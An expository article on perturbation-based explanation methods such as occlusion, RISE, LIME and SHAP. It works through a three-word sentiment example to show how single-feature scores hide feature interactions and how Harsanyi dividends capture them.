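# Perturbation-Based Explanations and How They Measure Feature Interactions

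## Explaining a prediction by hiding parts of the input

Perturbation-based explanation methods identify which parts of an input led a machine-learning model to a particular prediction. An investigator hides part of the input, such as a word, a patch of an image or a column of a table, runs the model again and records how the output changes. After enough runs with different parts hidden, the investigator can tell which parts mattered and which of those mattered only in combination. The two best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the recorded outputs, and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the prediction among the parts.

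Perturbation doesn't require access to a model's internals. Methods that trace gradients or internal activations do, and most high-performing language models are available only through a company's programming interface that exposes neither. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access: white-box (gradients and activations), gray-box (the model's numerical scores for possible outputs) and strict black-box (only the output text). Perturbation can work at all three levels, but it requires running the model many times, which Rezaee and colleagues consider prohibitive for models that generate text.

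### From a model to a value function

The explanation starts with a trained model *f*, one input *x*, and the number to be explained, *f(x)*. For a classifier, this number is usually the logit of the predicted class, the raw score before the model converts its scores into probabilities. A language model that writes an answer produces no such single number, so researchers construct one. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) hides parts of the prompt and measures how probable the model's original answer remains, using perplexity, which falls as a text becomes more probable. When only the output text is available, the number can be the similarity between the new answer and the original. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) calls any such conversion of output to a number a "scalarizer".

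Language models add a complication because they can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares two remedies. One stores the first answer to each masked prompt and reuses it, which gives the investigator a fixed function to explain but may lead users to think the model is less random than it is. The other averages over repeated queries to estimate the typical output, which requires more runs.

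A *feature* is one unit of the input that the investigator can keep or hide. The investigator chooses what counts as a unit. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses words in one task and sentences, whole documents or image patches in others, while the toolkit *ICX360* (2025) can split a text into sentences, phrases or words. A *mask* specifies which features to keep and which to hide in one run of the model, and the *coalition* *S* is the set of features that the mask keeps. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so three words give eight and twenty words give about a million.

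Most models cannot accept an input with a hole in it, so something has to stand in for a hidden feature. That stand-in is the *baseline*. It may be zero, an average, a special mask token or a sample from data, and the choice can change the explanation a good deal. Once the investigator has settled on a baseline, every coalition has a number attached to it:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the kept features at their original values and $b_{\bar S}$ for the baseline in all the other positions. The *value function* *v(S)* is the model's score when the input keeps only the features in *S* and the baseline replaces the rest. If the baseline is a sample from data, *v(S)* is the average output over many samples. The score with everything hidden is *v*(∅), and the score for the complete input is *v(N)*, where *N* is the set of all features.

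A perturbation method computes everything it can report about a prediction from this function. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the choice of function as often the most consequential modelling choice in methods based on game theory, and trace much of the disagreement between explanations to differences in how it is defined. The original papers also differ in notation. Most authors, including Butler and colleagues, write *S* for the kept features, but Kang and colleagues first define *S* as the hidden ones.

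### A three-word example

Suppose a sentiment model scores the phrase "was not bad", with positive scores for praise and negative scores for complaint. The phrase comes from "That was not bad", an example sentence that Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) tested on a real sentiment model in *Towards Symbolic XAI*. The model and scores below are invented, and the numbers are small enough to check by hand.

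| Kept words *S* | Hidden words | Score *v(S)* |
|---|---|---|
| none | was, not, bad | 0 |
| was | not, bad | 0 |
| not | was, bad | −1 |
| bad | was, not | −3 |
| was, not | bad | −1 |
| was, bad | not | −3 |
| not, bad | was | 2 |
| was, not, bad | none | 3 |

We assume the score is zero when everything is hidden, which simplifies the arithmetic. Schnake and colleagues make the same assumption. With a real model, this score, *v*(∅), is rarely zero, and most methods that split a prediction among features explain the difference *v(N)* − *v*(∅).

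"Bad" by itself scores −3, the lowest value in the table, and "not bad" scores 2. Adding "bad" lowers the score by 3 when the phrase is empty and raises it by 3 when the phrase is "not". A single number for "bad" has to combine these two effects, and a reader cannot recover both from it. A number near zero would be especially misleading, because it would look like the score of a word that has no effect. Adding "was" changes nothing in three of the four possible settings and raises the score by 1 when "not" and "bad" are both present.

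Negation is the most familiar interaction between features, but there are others. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress", in which two discouraging words combine into praise. Similarly, a question that needs facts from two documents cannot be answered from either one alone. In chemistry, Schnake and colleagues explained the predicted energy of a molecule in which a hydrogen atom moves from one oxygen atom to another. The scores of single atoms showed no clear trend, but the scores of oxygen–hydrogen pairs reflected the change. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) reports a similar result for carbon–nitrogen and nitrogen–oxygen pairs.

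In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) examined eight real tabular datasets with six families of model and labeled each feature of each prediction by how it acted. For instance, a feature could have the same effect alone and in context, or the other features could amplify its effect, make it redundant, switch it off or reverse it. Among pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values, 45–57% had different labels. The exact share depends partly on the threshold for the smallest effect worth counting, but it is much too large to be explained by a few unusual cases like double negatives.

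A list of single-word scores can lead someone to fix the wrong thing, as an example in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem with the moral ambiguity removed, so that one answer was plainly correct, and the model gave that answer only 8% of the time. SHAP identified individual occurrences of the word "trolley" as the main cause, but replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" barely helped. A search for joint effects identified four words acting together (both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever"), and replacing all four with synonyms reduced the failure rate to near zero. This is one prompt, and replacing four words disturbs a text more than replacing one or two, so the example doesn't establish much about language models in general.

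### Three choices behind every method

Researchers developed perturbation methods separately, in different areas of machine learning and under different names. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 of these methods, apart from minor variations, have the same structure and differ in only three choices. They named the class *removal-based explanations*.

1. **How to remove a feature.** A method may set it to zero, average the model's output over other values of the feature, or train a separate model that never had the feature at all.
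2. **Which output to examine.** This may be the prediction for one input, the model's error on that input, or its error over a whole dataset. Studying one prediction gives a *local* explanation, and studying a dataset gives a *global* one. The three-word example is local.
3. **How to summarise the results.** A method may report the effect of removing each feature by itself, fit an additive formula, compute Shapley values (a feature's average contribution over all orders of adding the features), or pick out a small set of features that keeps the score high.

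Seen this way, some apparently distinct methods are very similar. Occlusion and RISE, both popular for images, set hidden features to zero and examine the prediction. Occlusion then reports the effect of removing one feature, whereas RISE reports the average output over random masks that keep it. PredDiff uses the same summary as occlusion but replaces hidden features with values that are plausible given the rest of the input. Because the choices are largely interchangeable, Covert and colleagues could combine them into more than 60 new methods. They also point out that the underlying reasoning goes back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that differ in a single respect.

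Removing a feature properly is harder than it sounds. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter version of the work, requires that the output for a coalition of kept features depend only on those features. Some image methods fail this condition because they hide a region by blurring it, which leaves a large object such as a mountain visible to the model. LIME's default method for tabular data also fails, because the replacement values depend on the removed feature's original value.

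The summary determines how much of the joint effects an explanation includes, so *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) classifies summaries by whether they include none, part or all of them. It also extends the scheme from single features to groups. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results can differ, using a model that contains the term 3·X₁·X₂, where X₂ is equally often +1 and −1. If the investigator keeps only X₁ and averages over everything else, X₁ has no effect, because the positive and negative cases cancel. If the investigator removes only X₁, its effect is the entire product. Both results correctly describe the same model. In the *GRANITE* framework, two methods that examine the same output and score the same kind of thing can disagree only because they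 remove features differently or treat joint effects differently.

### Surrogates and faithfulness

Every summary throws information away, and it helps to know how much. One way to find out is to treat the explanation as a prediction rule. A *surrogate* is a simpler function, written $\hat v(S)$, that an investigator fits to the model's outputs on masked inputs. It might be one weight per word, or a short list of words and word groups with a number for each. The usual measure of its accuracy is *faithfulness*, or R²:

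$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{S} \left(\hat v(S) - v(S)\right)^2}{\sum_{S} \left(v(S) - \bar v\right)^2}$$

Both sums run over all 2ⁿ coalitions, and $\bar v$ is the average of *v(S)* over them. R² is the share of variance in the model's masked outputs that the surrogate predicts. It is 1 for a surrogate with no errors, 0 for one that always predicts the average, and negative for one that does worse than that.

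Faithfulness can be computed in full for the three-word phrase. One possible surrogate outputs −3 if the phrase keeps "bad" without "not", 2 if it keeps both, and 0 otherwise. It matches the table in five rows and is off by 1 in the other three ("not"; "was, not"; and the complete phrase), so the squared errors add up to 3. The average score in the table is −0.375, and the squared distances from that average add up to 31.875. Faithfulness is therefore 1 − 3/31.875, or about 0.91.

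Longer inputs have too many coalitions to run them all, so researchers estimate R² on a random sample of masks. Kang and colleagues use 10,000 test masks per input, and Butler and colleagues use 1,000. Butler and colleagues note that SHAP scores, used as a surrogate in the earlier SPEX experiments, had an R² below zero. This is only a limited criticism of SHAP, because Shapley values are designed to divide up one prediction fairly, not to predict the output under random masks.

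A high R² can also mislead. A surrogate that copies the whole table of coalitions gets a perfect 1 but explains nothing, so R² means little without the surrogate's size. The formula gives every coalition equal weight. In a 300-word review, nearly all coalitions keep about half of the words, so R² mostly measures how well the surrogate matches the model on texts with many words missing. The complete text, which the user asked about, has almost no effect on it. Even the three-rule surrogate, with an R² of 0.91, gives "was not bad" a score of 2, while the model gives it 3.

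## Scoring one feature at a time with occlusion, random masks and Shapley values

Most perturbation methods give each feature a single score, and these scores can differ between methods even when the methods use the same value function. For "was not bad", the methods below give the word "bad" scores between −0.25 and 4. None of these is close to −3, the score of "bad" on its own.

### Removing one feature at a time

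Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier had located the object in a photograph or was relying on the background. Their method, *occlusion*, covers one part of the image at a time with a grey square and records the classifier's output. The square has a fixed size and moves across the image in fixed steps, from left to right and top to bottom, with the model run at each position. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the result as a heat map of the changes in output.

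For separate features such as words, the occlusion score of feature *i* is the drop in the model's score when only that feature is hidden:

$$o_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

This takes *n* + 1 runs of the model, one for the complete input and one for each feature. In the three-word example, the complete phrase scores 3. It scores 2 without "was", −3 without "not" and −1 without "bad". The occlusion scores are 1 for "was", 6 for "not" and 4 for "bad". They add up to 11, although the phrase scores only 3, because the praise comes from "not" and "bad" together. Deleting either word removes it, so occlusion counts it once for each word.

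Occlusion makes the opposite mistake when one feature can stand in for another. Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature *x*₁ or feature *x*₂ is present and 0 otherwise, and both are present. Hiding *x*₁ leaves the output at 1 because *x*₂ is still present, so *x*₁ scores 0, and *x*₂ scores 0 for the same reason. Anyone reading these scores would conclude that neither feature matters, but hiding both lowers the output to 0.

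This is a practical problem, because researchers now use the same method, under the name *leave-one-out*, to find out which passages in a language model's prompt led to its answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses a version called AttriBoT, which scores a passage $c_i$ by how much less likely the model's response *Y* becomes without it:

$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C, X) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, X)$$

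Here *C* is the set of all passages and *X* is the rest of the prompt. The study then sets negative scores to zero and converts the others to shares of the total. A passage with at least an equal share (1/*k* for *k* passages) counts as a source of the answer. The study treats the content of any other passage as something the model mostly knew already. But if two passages state the same fact, deleting either one may barely change the response. Both could then be labeled as prior knowledge, even if the model learned the fact from the prompt.

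Leave-one-out can also require many model calls, since a long prompt can contain many passages. According to *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), existing ways to speed it up include reusing stored computation, scoring large blocks of text before smaller ones, and substituting a proxy model. The paper studies how many model calls are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once, with a guarantee that holds under a stability condition.

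### Averaging over plausible replacements

Photographs rarely contain grey squares, so a classifier may react to the square itself. Prediction difference analysis, or *PredDiff*, instead averages the classifier's predictions over plausible replacements. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes the procedure for images, which takes a classifier, an image, a class of interest and a probability model of image patches.

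1. Choose a small patch, and a larger patch that contains it.
2. Draw a replacement for the small patch from the probability model, given the pixels around it in the larger patch. Run the classifier on the altered image.
3. Repeat step 2 several times and average the probabilities.
4. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original prediction, and add the difference to the score of every pixel in the small patch.
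5. Move to the next patch. At the end, divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that included it.

The output is again a heat map. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) found no significant difference from using more than ten replacements per patch. It also tested patches taken from the same position in other images, which ignore the surrounding pixels. These gave less focused maps and assigned too much importance to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

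The redundancy problem remains even when replacements fit their surroundings. If the pixels around a patch reveal its content, the patch will get a low score even when the classifier depends on it.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) reworked the method in *PredDiff* and compared logarithms of probabilities instead of log-odds. Occlusion is the special case with a single fixed replacement, which they consider potentially unreliable. In the three-word example the baseline is fixed, so there is nothing to average, and PredDiff gives the same 1, 6 and 4 on the raw scores. The compute required is proportional to the number of features scored times the number of replacements for each, so scoring only a few features takes little compute.

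PredDiff scores don't generally add up to the prediction either. Blücher and colleagues see this as an advantage for models whose features interact, because joint effects don't have to be folded into single-feature scores to reach a fixed total. That seems right, but a reader who has only the scores still can't tell which of them contain a joint effect.

### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid many parts of the image at once. The RISE score of a feature is the average output over random masks that keep it:

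$$r_i = \mathbb{E}\left[v(S) \mid i \in S\right]$$

The input is a model that returns a score for the class of interest, an image and a number of masks. The steps are:

1. Fill a small grid (7 × 7 in the experiments) with ones and zeros at random, with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, smoothing the edges, and shift it by a random number of pixels.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, so that pixels under a zero turn black, and record the model's score.
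4. After all the runs, average the masks, weighting each by its score, and divide by the average value of a mask.

RISE uses a coarse grid because hiding pixels independently would create a vast number of possible masks, and because scattered changes to single pixels can shift a classifier's output in misleading ways. The smoothing makes a RISE mask dim some pixels only partly, unlike the all-or-nothing masks in the definition above.

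In one example, a network labelled a photograph of sheep as containing a cow. The RISE map showed that it had recognised only the white sheep and mistaken the black one for a cow, possibly because its training data contained few black sheep.

For the three-word phrase, we can average the outputs of all the coalitions that keep a given word. The four that keep "bad" have outputs of −3, −3, 2 and 3, which average −0.25. The average for "was" is also −0.25, and for "not" it is 0.75. "Was" never lowers the output, but its score is negative because the average over all eight coalitions is −0.375, which is the score a word with no effect would get. RISE scores are therefore only useful for comparing features with one another, and here they don't distinguish "was" from "bad".

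Petsiuk and colleagues tested the maps by deleting pixels in order of importance and measuring how fast the predicted probability fell. For the ResNet50 network on ImageNet photographs, the area under this curve was 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for a sliding occlusion window (lower is better). RISE also did best when they added pixels instead of deleting them. However, RISE ran the network on 8,000 masked versions of each image, compared with 1,000 for LIME and about 440 for the sliding window, based on its stated window and step sizes. Some of RISE's advantage may come from these extra runs.

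RISE is still in use, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) includes it in a review of explanation methods for object detectors. Petsiuk and colleagues reported that RISE maps are sometimes noisy, especially for images with objects of different sizes, and showed examples with leftover noise in the background. The review's description of the maps as "noise-free" is therefore too generous.

### Fitting a linear surrogate

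*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reports the surrogate's weights. LIME takes a model, one input, a number of samples, a measure of similarity and the length *K* of the explanation.

1. Choose at random how many features to keep, then choose which ones, and run the model on the result.
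2. Give the sample a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the complete input, $\pi = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where σ sets how fast the weight falls.
3. Once all the samples are in, select *K* features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero.
4. Fit the weights of those *K* features by weighted least squares.

The output is a short list of features with positive or negative weights. For images, the features are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and the method hides a patch by turning it grey. With 5,000 samples, explaining a random forest's prediction on a laptop took under 3 seconds, while explaining one from the image network Inception took about 10 minutes.

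Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the explanation listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from email headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the "Atheism" class, a pattern that the accuracy figure did not reveal.

The width σ can matter a great deal. For "was not bad", we can run all eight coalitions, use the number of hidden words as the squared distance, and fit one weight per word plus a constant. (LIME itself uses a different distance for text.)

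| Weight of a coalition | was | not | bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Halves with each hidden word | 0.44 | 3.44 | 1.44 |
| Almost all on the complete phrase and its nearest neighbours | close to 1 | close to 6 | close to 4 |

The weight for "bad" rises from 0.25 to nearly 4 without any change to the model. In the narrowest setting, LIME reproduces the occlusion scores. In the widest setting, its surrogate has a faithfulness (R²) of only 0.33. Least squares minimises the error that R² measures, so no other linear surrogate can have a higher R² on this phrase.

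Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating the explanation's faithfulness and showing it to the user. They also pointed out that the choice of features can rule out the right explanation. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can explain why. Researchers working on language models still use the same basic method. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* lists sparse surrogates, fitted to outputs with parts of the context removed, among existing ways to trace an answer to its sources.

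### Sharing the prediction with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply it to a prediction, imagine starting with every feature hidden and revealing them one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in score when it appears. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all *n*! orders:

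$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before *i* in the order π. Three words have six orders:

| Order | was | not | bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| was, not, bad | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| was, bad, not | 0 | 6 | −3 |
| not, was, bad | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| not, bad, was | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| bad, was, not | 0 | 6 | −3 |
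| bad, not, was | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| **Average** | **1/3** | **7/3** | **1/3** |

Each row adds up to 3 because its changes take the value from *v*(∅) = 0 to *v(N)* = 3, so the averages also add up to 3. "Bad" gets −3 in the three orders where it comes before "not" and 3 or 4 in the three where it comes after. These values nearly cancel, leaving "bad" with a slightly positive score, the same as that of "was".

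Many orders share the same comparison, so we can group them by the coalition *S* that is already in place when *i* arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With three features, it is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 when *S* has one feature and 1/3 when it has two. For "bad" this gives (−3)/3 + (−3)/6 + 3/6 + 4/3 = 1/3, as before. The last term uses the occlusion score, 4. The other terms use the effects of "bad" in shorter phrases, and together they lower the total by 1. In the example with *x*₁ or *x*₂, each feature adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so both get 1/2 and stay on the list.

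The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to *v(N)* − *v*(∅).
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same score.
- *Null player*: a feature that never changes the score of any coalition gets 0.
- *Additivity*: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

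Occlusion satisfies all of these axioms except efficiency. RISE fails efficiency and also the null-player axiom, since it gives a feature with no effect the overall average. The axioms are a good reason to prefer Shapley values for dividing a prediction among features. They are a weaker reason when the aim is to predict the effect of editing the input. For example, deleting "bad" lowers the score by 4, not by 1/3.

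The axioms also apply to the value function, not directly to the model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a mortality model that does not use body mass index. Body mass index still received a high Shapley value, because the value function filled in hidden features using their correlations with the visible ones.

### Estimating Shapley values

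Calculating Shapley values exactly requires all 2ⁿ coalitions, so researchers usually estimate them when there are more than about twenty features. One way is to draw a few hundred random orders, reveal the features one at a time in each order, and average how much the model's output changes when each feature is revealed. Each run of the model is used for two features, the one just revealed and the next one, and the estimates always add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.

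Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and found another way to do the calculation. They showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the investigator removes the penalty on complexity and replaces the distance-based weight with this one, the *Shapley kernel*:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the complete coalition, so the regression constrains the surrogate to match the model exactly on both. The resulting algorithm, *KernelSHAP*, takes a value function and a limit on the number of model runs. It samples coalitions, runs the model on each, solves the constrained weighted regression, and returns one weight per feature.

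With three features, the kernel gives all six remaining coalitions the same weight, 1/3. The regression minimises the squared error over those six rows, with the word weights constrained to sum to 3, and again gives 1/3, 7/3 and 1/3. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. LIME's kernel, in contrast, gives high weight only to coalitions close to the complete input, and Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's choices do not in general recover Shapley values.

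These weights and constraints help explain why SHAP scores had a negative R² in the SPEX experiments. The Shapley values for "was not bad" also have a negative R², −0.56, when used as a surrogate for all eight coalitions.

Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on three tabular datasets. With 10 and 79 features, KernelSHAP with *paired sampling* was the most accurate. Paired sampling matches every sampled coalition with the coalition of all the other features. With 280 features, methods that score each feature separately and use more runs on features with variable effects were more accurate. They suspected that this was because large datasets contain many features that have almost no effect. When they tested this by adding 100 useless features to the smallest dataset, accuracy fell least for the methods that adapt their sampling.

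### Using interactions to improve the estimates

KernelSHAP approximates the value function with a linear formula, and interactions between features act as errors in that fit. If the sample contains every coalition, these errors do no harm, but in a small sample they distort the estimates. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, added terms for groups of features to the formula:

$$\hat v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i + \sum_{T \in \mathcal{I},\; T \subseteq S} \phi_T$$

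The set $\mathcal{I}$ lists the groups to include, such as all pairs, and a group's term counts only when the coalition keeps every member of the group. PolySHAP fits the formula to sampled coalitions with the Shapley kernel. It then converts the coefficients into Shapley values by dividing each group's coefficient equally among its members and adding each share to that member's own coefficient. For the function *x*₁ or *x*₂, the coefficients are 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair, so each feature ends up with 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. When the formula includes every possible group, the coefficients are the joint effects known as Harsanyi dividends. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the method gives exact Shapley values when fitted to all coalitions, whichever groups the formula includes.

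They also explained why paired sampling works so well, which had been unclear. They proved that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as PolySHAP with all pairs, provided there are enough samples to fit the pair terms. For example, suppose two features add 1 to the score only when both are present. A coalition that keeps both scores 1 more than its complement, one that keeps neither scores 1 less, and one that keeps a single feature of the pair scores the same. Giving each feature 1/2 predicts all three differences exactly, so the interaction causes no error in a linear fit to these differences. Paired sampling therefore corrects for every two-feature interaction without estimating any of them.

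As a result, PolySHAP improves on paired KernelSHAP only when it includes groups of three or more. Fumagalli and colleagues tested this on 15 prediction tasks, with 30 inputs each and up to 20,000 runs per input. The table shows the estimates' average squared error under paired sampling for four of the tasks. RegressionMSR, a competing method, fits decision trees to the masked outputs.

| Task | Features | KernelSHAP | PolySHAP with triples | RegressionMSR |
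|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing prices (tabular) | 8 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Real estate (tabular) | 15 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 9 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 14 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

On the two tabular tasks, the error fell by factors of about 140 and 1,900. On images and text it fell by only about a fifth to a quarter, and RegressionMSR was more accurate. The tabular models were random forests with trees at most ten levels deep, so low-order formulas may fit them better than they fit neural networks.

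The number of terms also grows quickly with the number of features. Including all triples requires 469 coefficients for 14 features, but more than 170,000 for the 101 features of the largest task, and the method needs more runs than coefficients. On tasks with 60 or more features, Fumagalli and colleagues could add only a small selection of triples, and the gains were modest. Competing methods were clearly better at ranking all the features correctly on those tasks.

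### What a single score cannot show

Better estimates bring the numbers closer to the true Shapley values, but they are still one number per feature. Consider three models with two features, both present, that all output 1:

| Model | *x*₁ alone | *x*₂ alone | Both | Occlusion scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Both features are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
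| Each feature adds half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The Shapley values are the same for all three models, so they can't show whether a feature's effect depends on another feature. The occlusion scores do differ between the models. If they add up to less than the prediction, that suggests redundant features, and if they add up to more, that suggests features that must be present together to have their effect. But in a longer input these differences can cancel out, and the total doesn't show which features are involved.

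None of the methods above provides that information. Suppose a model with four features adds 1 to its score if *x*₁ or *x*₂ is present, and another 1 if *x*₃ or *x*₄ is present. A second model pairs *x*₁ with *x*₃ and *x*₂ with *x*₄ instead. When all four features are present, occlusion gives every feature 0 in both models, and the Shapley value gives every feature 1/2. RISE and LIME, run on all coalitions, also give both models the same scores. The difference appears only when the investigator hides *x*₁ and *x*₂ together, which lowers the first model's score from 2 to 1 and leaves the second's at 2.

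## Measuring what a group of features does jointly

Hiding *x*₁ and *x*₂ together distinguishes the two four-feature models, but the drop in score from hiding features together combines their joint effect with their separate effects. In "was not bad", hiding both "not" and "bad" lowers the score from 3 to 0. The joint effect of the two words raises the score by more than 3, but their separate effects lower it, so the drop is only 3.

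An *interaction* is the part of a group's joint effect that its smaller subgroups do not explain. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) stress in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* that the term describes how features behave inside a predictive model, not whether they are correlated in the input. Words that often occur together may still contribute separately to the model's output, and unrelated columns of a table may interact strongly.

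### Pairs, triples and larger groups

Start with everything hidden. Adding feature *i* changes the score by *v(i)* − *v*(∅), and adding feature *j* changes it by *v(j)* − *v*(∅). If the two acted separately, adding both would change the score by the sum of these amounts. The interaction is the difference between the actual change and that sum:

$$m(ij) = v(ij) - v(i) - v(j) + v(\emptyset)$$

For "not" and "bad", this gives 2 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 6. Adding the two words' separate effects would give "not bad" a score of −4, but the model scores it 2.

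The last term, *v*(∅), is easy to forget. For a model that outputs 5 for every input, the formula correctly gives an interaction of 5 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 0, but without *v*(∅) it would give −5. Schnake and colleagues assume *v*(∅) is zero and leave it out. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) keeps it, which is safer with a real model.

For three features, the interaction is what remains after subtracting the constant, the three single effects and the three pair interactions. Written in terms of the model's outputs, it is:

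$$m(ijk) = v(ijk) - v(ij) - v(ik) - v(jk) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k) - v(\emptyset)$$

The single outputs have a plus sign because each one belongs to two pairs. Subtracting the pairs removes each single output twice, so the formula adds it back once. This is the *inclusion-exclusion* principle, which also gives the size of a union of overlapping sets. *Dressed coherent states in finite quantum systems* (2017) applies the same formulas in quantum physics and describes the principle as a way to find overlaps and avoid double-counting.

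The pattern continues for a group *S* of any size:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

An output gets a plus sign if its coalition lacks an even number of the group's members and a minus sign if it lacks an odd number. The result is the *Harsanyi dividend* of *S*. The number of features in *S* is the *order* of the interaction. The three-word phrase has these dividends:

| Group | Calculation | Dividend |
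|---|---|---|
| was | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 − 0 | −1 |
| bad | −3 − 0 | −3 |
| was, not | −1 − 0 + 1 + 0 | 0 |
| was, bad | −3 − 0 + 3 + 0 | 0 |
| not, bad | 2 + 1 + 3 + 0 | 6 |
| was, not, bad | 3 + 1 + 3 − 2 + 0 − 1 − 3 − 0 | 1 |

*On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) traces the idea to Shapley's 1953 paper, which showed that every cooperative game is a weighted sum of very simple ones. In each simple game, a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of a particular group and 0 otherwise. In 1959 John Harsanyi interpreted the weights as dividends, positive or negative, that a group pays out to its members. Mathematicians call the same weights Möbius coefficients, after a formula from number theory that Gian-Carlo Rota generalised in 1964. Some machine-learning papers call them AND interactions, because the simple games work like a logical AND, and Schnake and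 colleagues call them multi-order terms.

### A complete description of the masked outputs

The dividend of a group is whatever remains of its output after subtracting the dividends of all its smaller subgroups, including the empty one. Adding those dividends back must therefore return the output, for every coalition *S*:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T)$$

"Not bad" has the dividends −1, −3 and 6, which add up to 2. The complete phrase adds one more dividend, 1, for a total of 3. With *w*, *n* and *b* equal to 1 when the model sees "was", "not" and "bad" and 0 otherwise, one line reproduces all eight rows of the table of scores:

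$$v = -n - 3b + 6nb + wnb$$

There are 2ⁿ outputs and 2ⁿ dividends, and each list determines the other. *On the coalitional decomposition of parameters of interest* (2023) notes that this equivalence is stronger than the classical inclusion-exclusion principle, where the implication runs only one way. The dividends are the only numbers that add up to the output for every coalition. Two models therefore have the same dividends only if they give the same output for every mask.

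Dividends distinguish the models that the single-feature scores could not. The three two-feature models have identical Shapley values but different dividends. When either feature is enough, each feature has a dividend of 1 and the pair has −1. When both are necessary, each feature has 0 and the pair has 1. When each adds half, each feature has 1/2 and the pair has 0. The pairs with a dividend of −1 are *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₃*x*₄ in the first four-feature model, and *x*₁*x*₃ and *x*₂*x*₄ in the second.

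Twenty features have about a million dividends. Fumagalli and colleagues, in their classification of explanation methods, call the full list difficult to interpret for this reason. It is useful mainly when most of the entries are close to zero. For example, all dividends of order two or higher are zero if each coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores. A feature that never changes any output also has a dividend of zero in every group that contains it.

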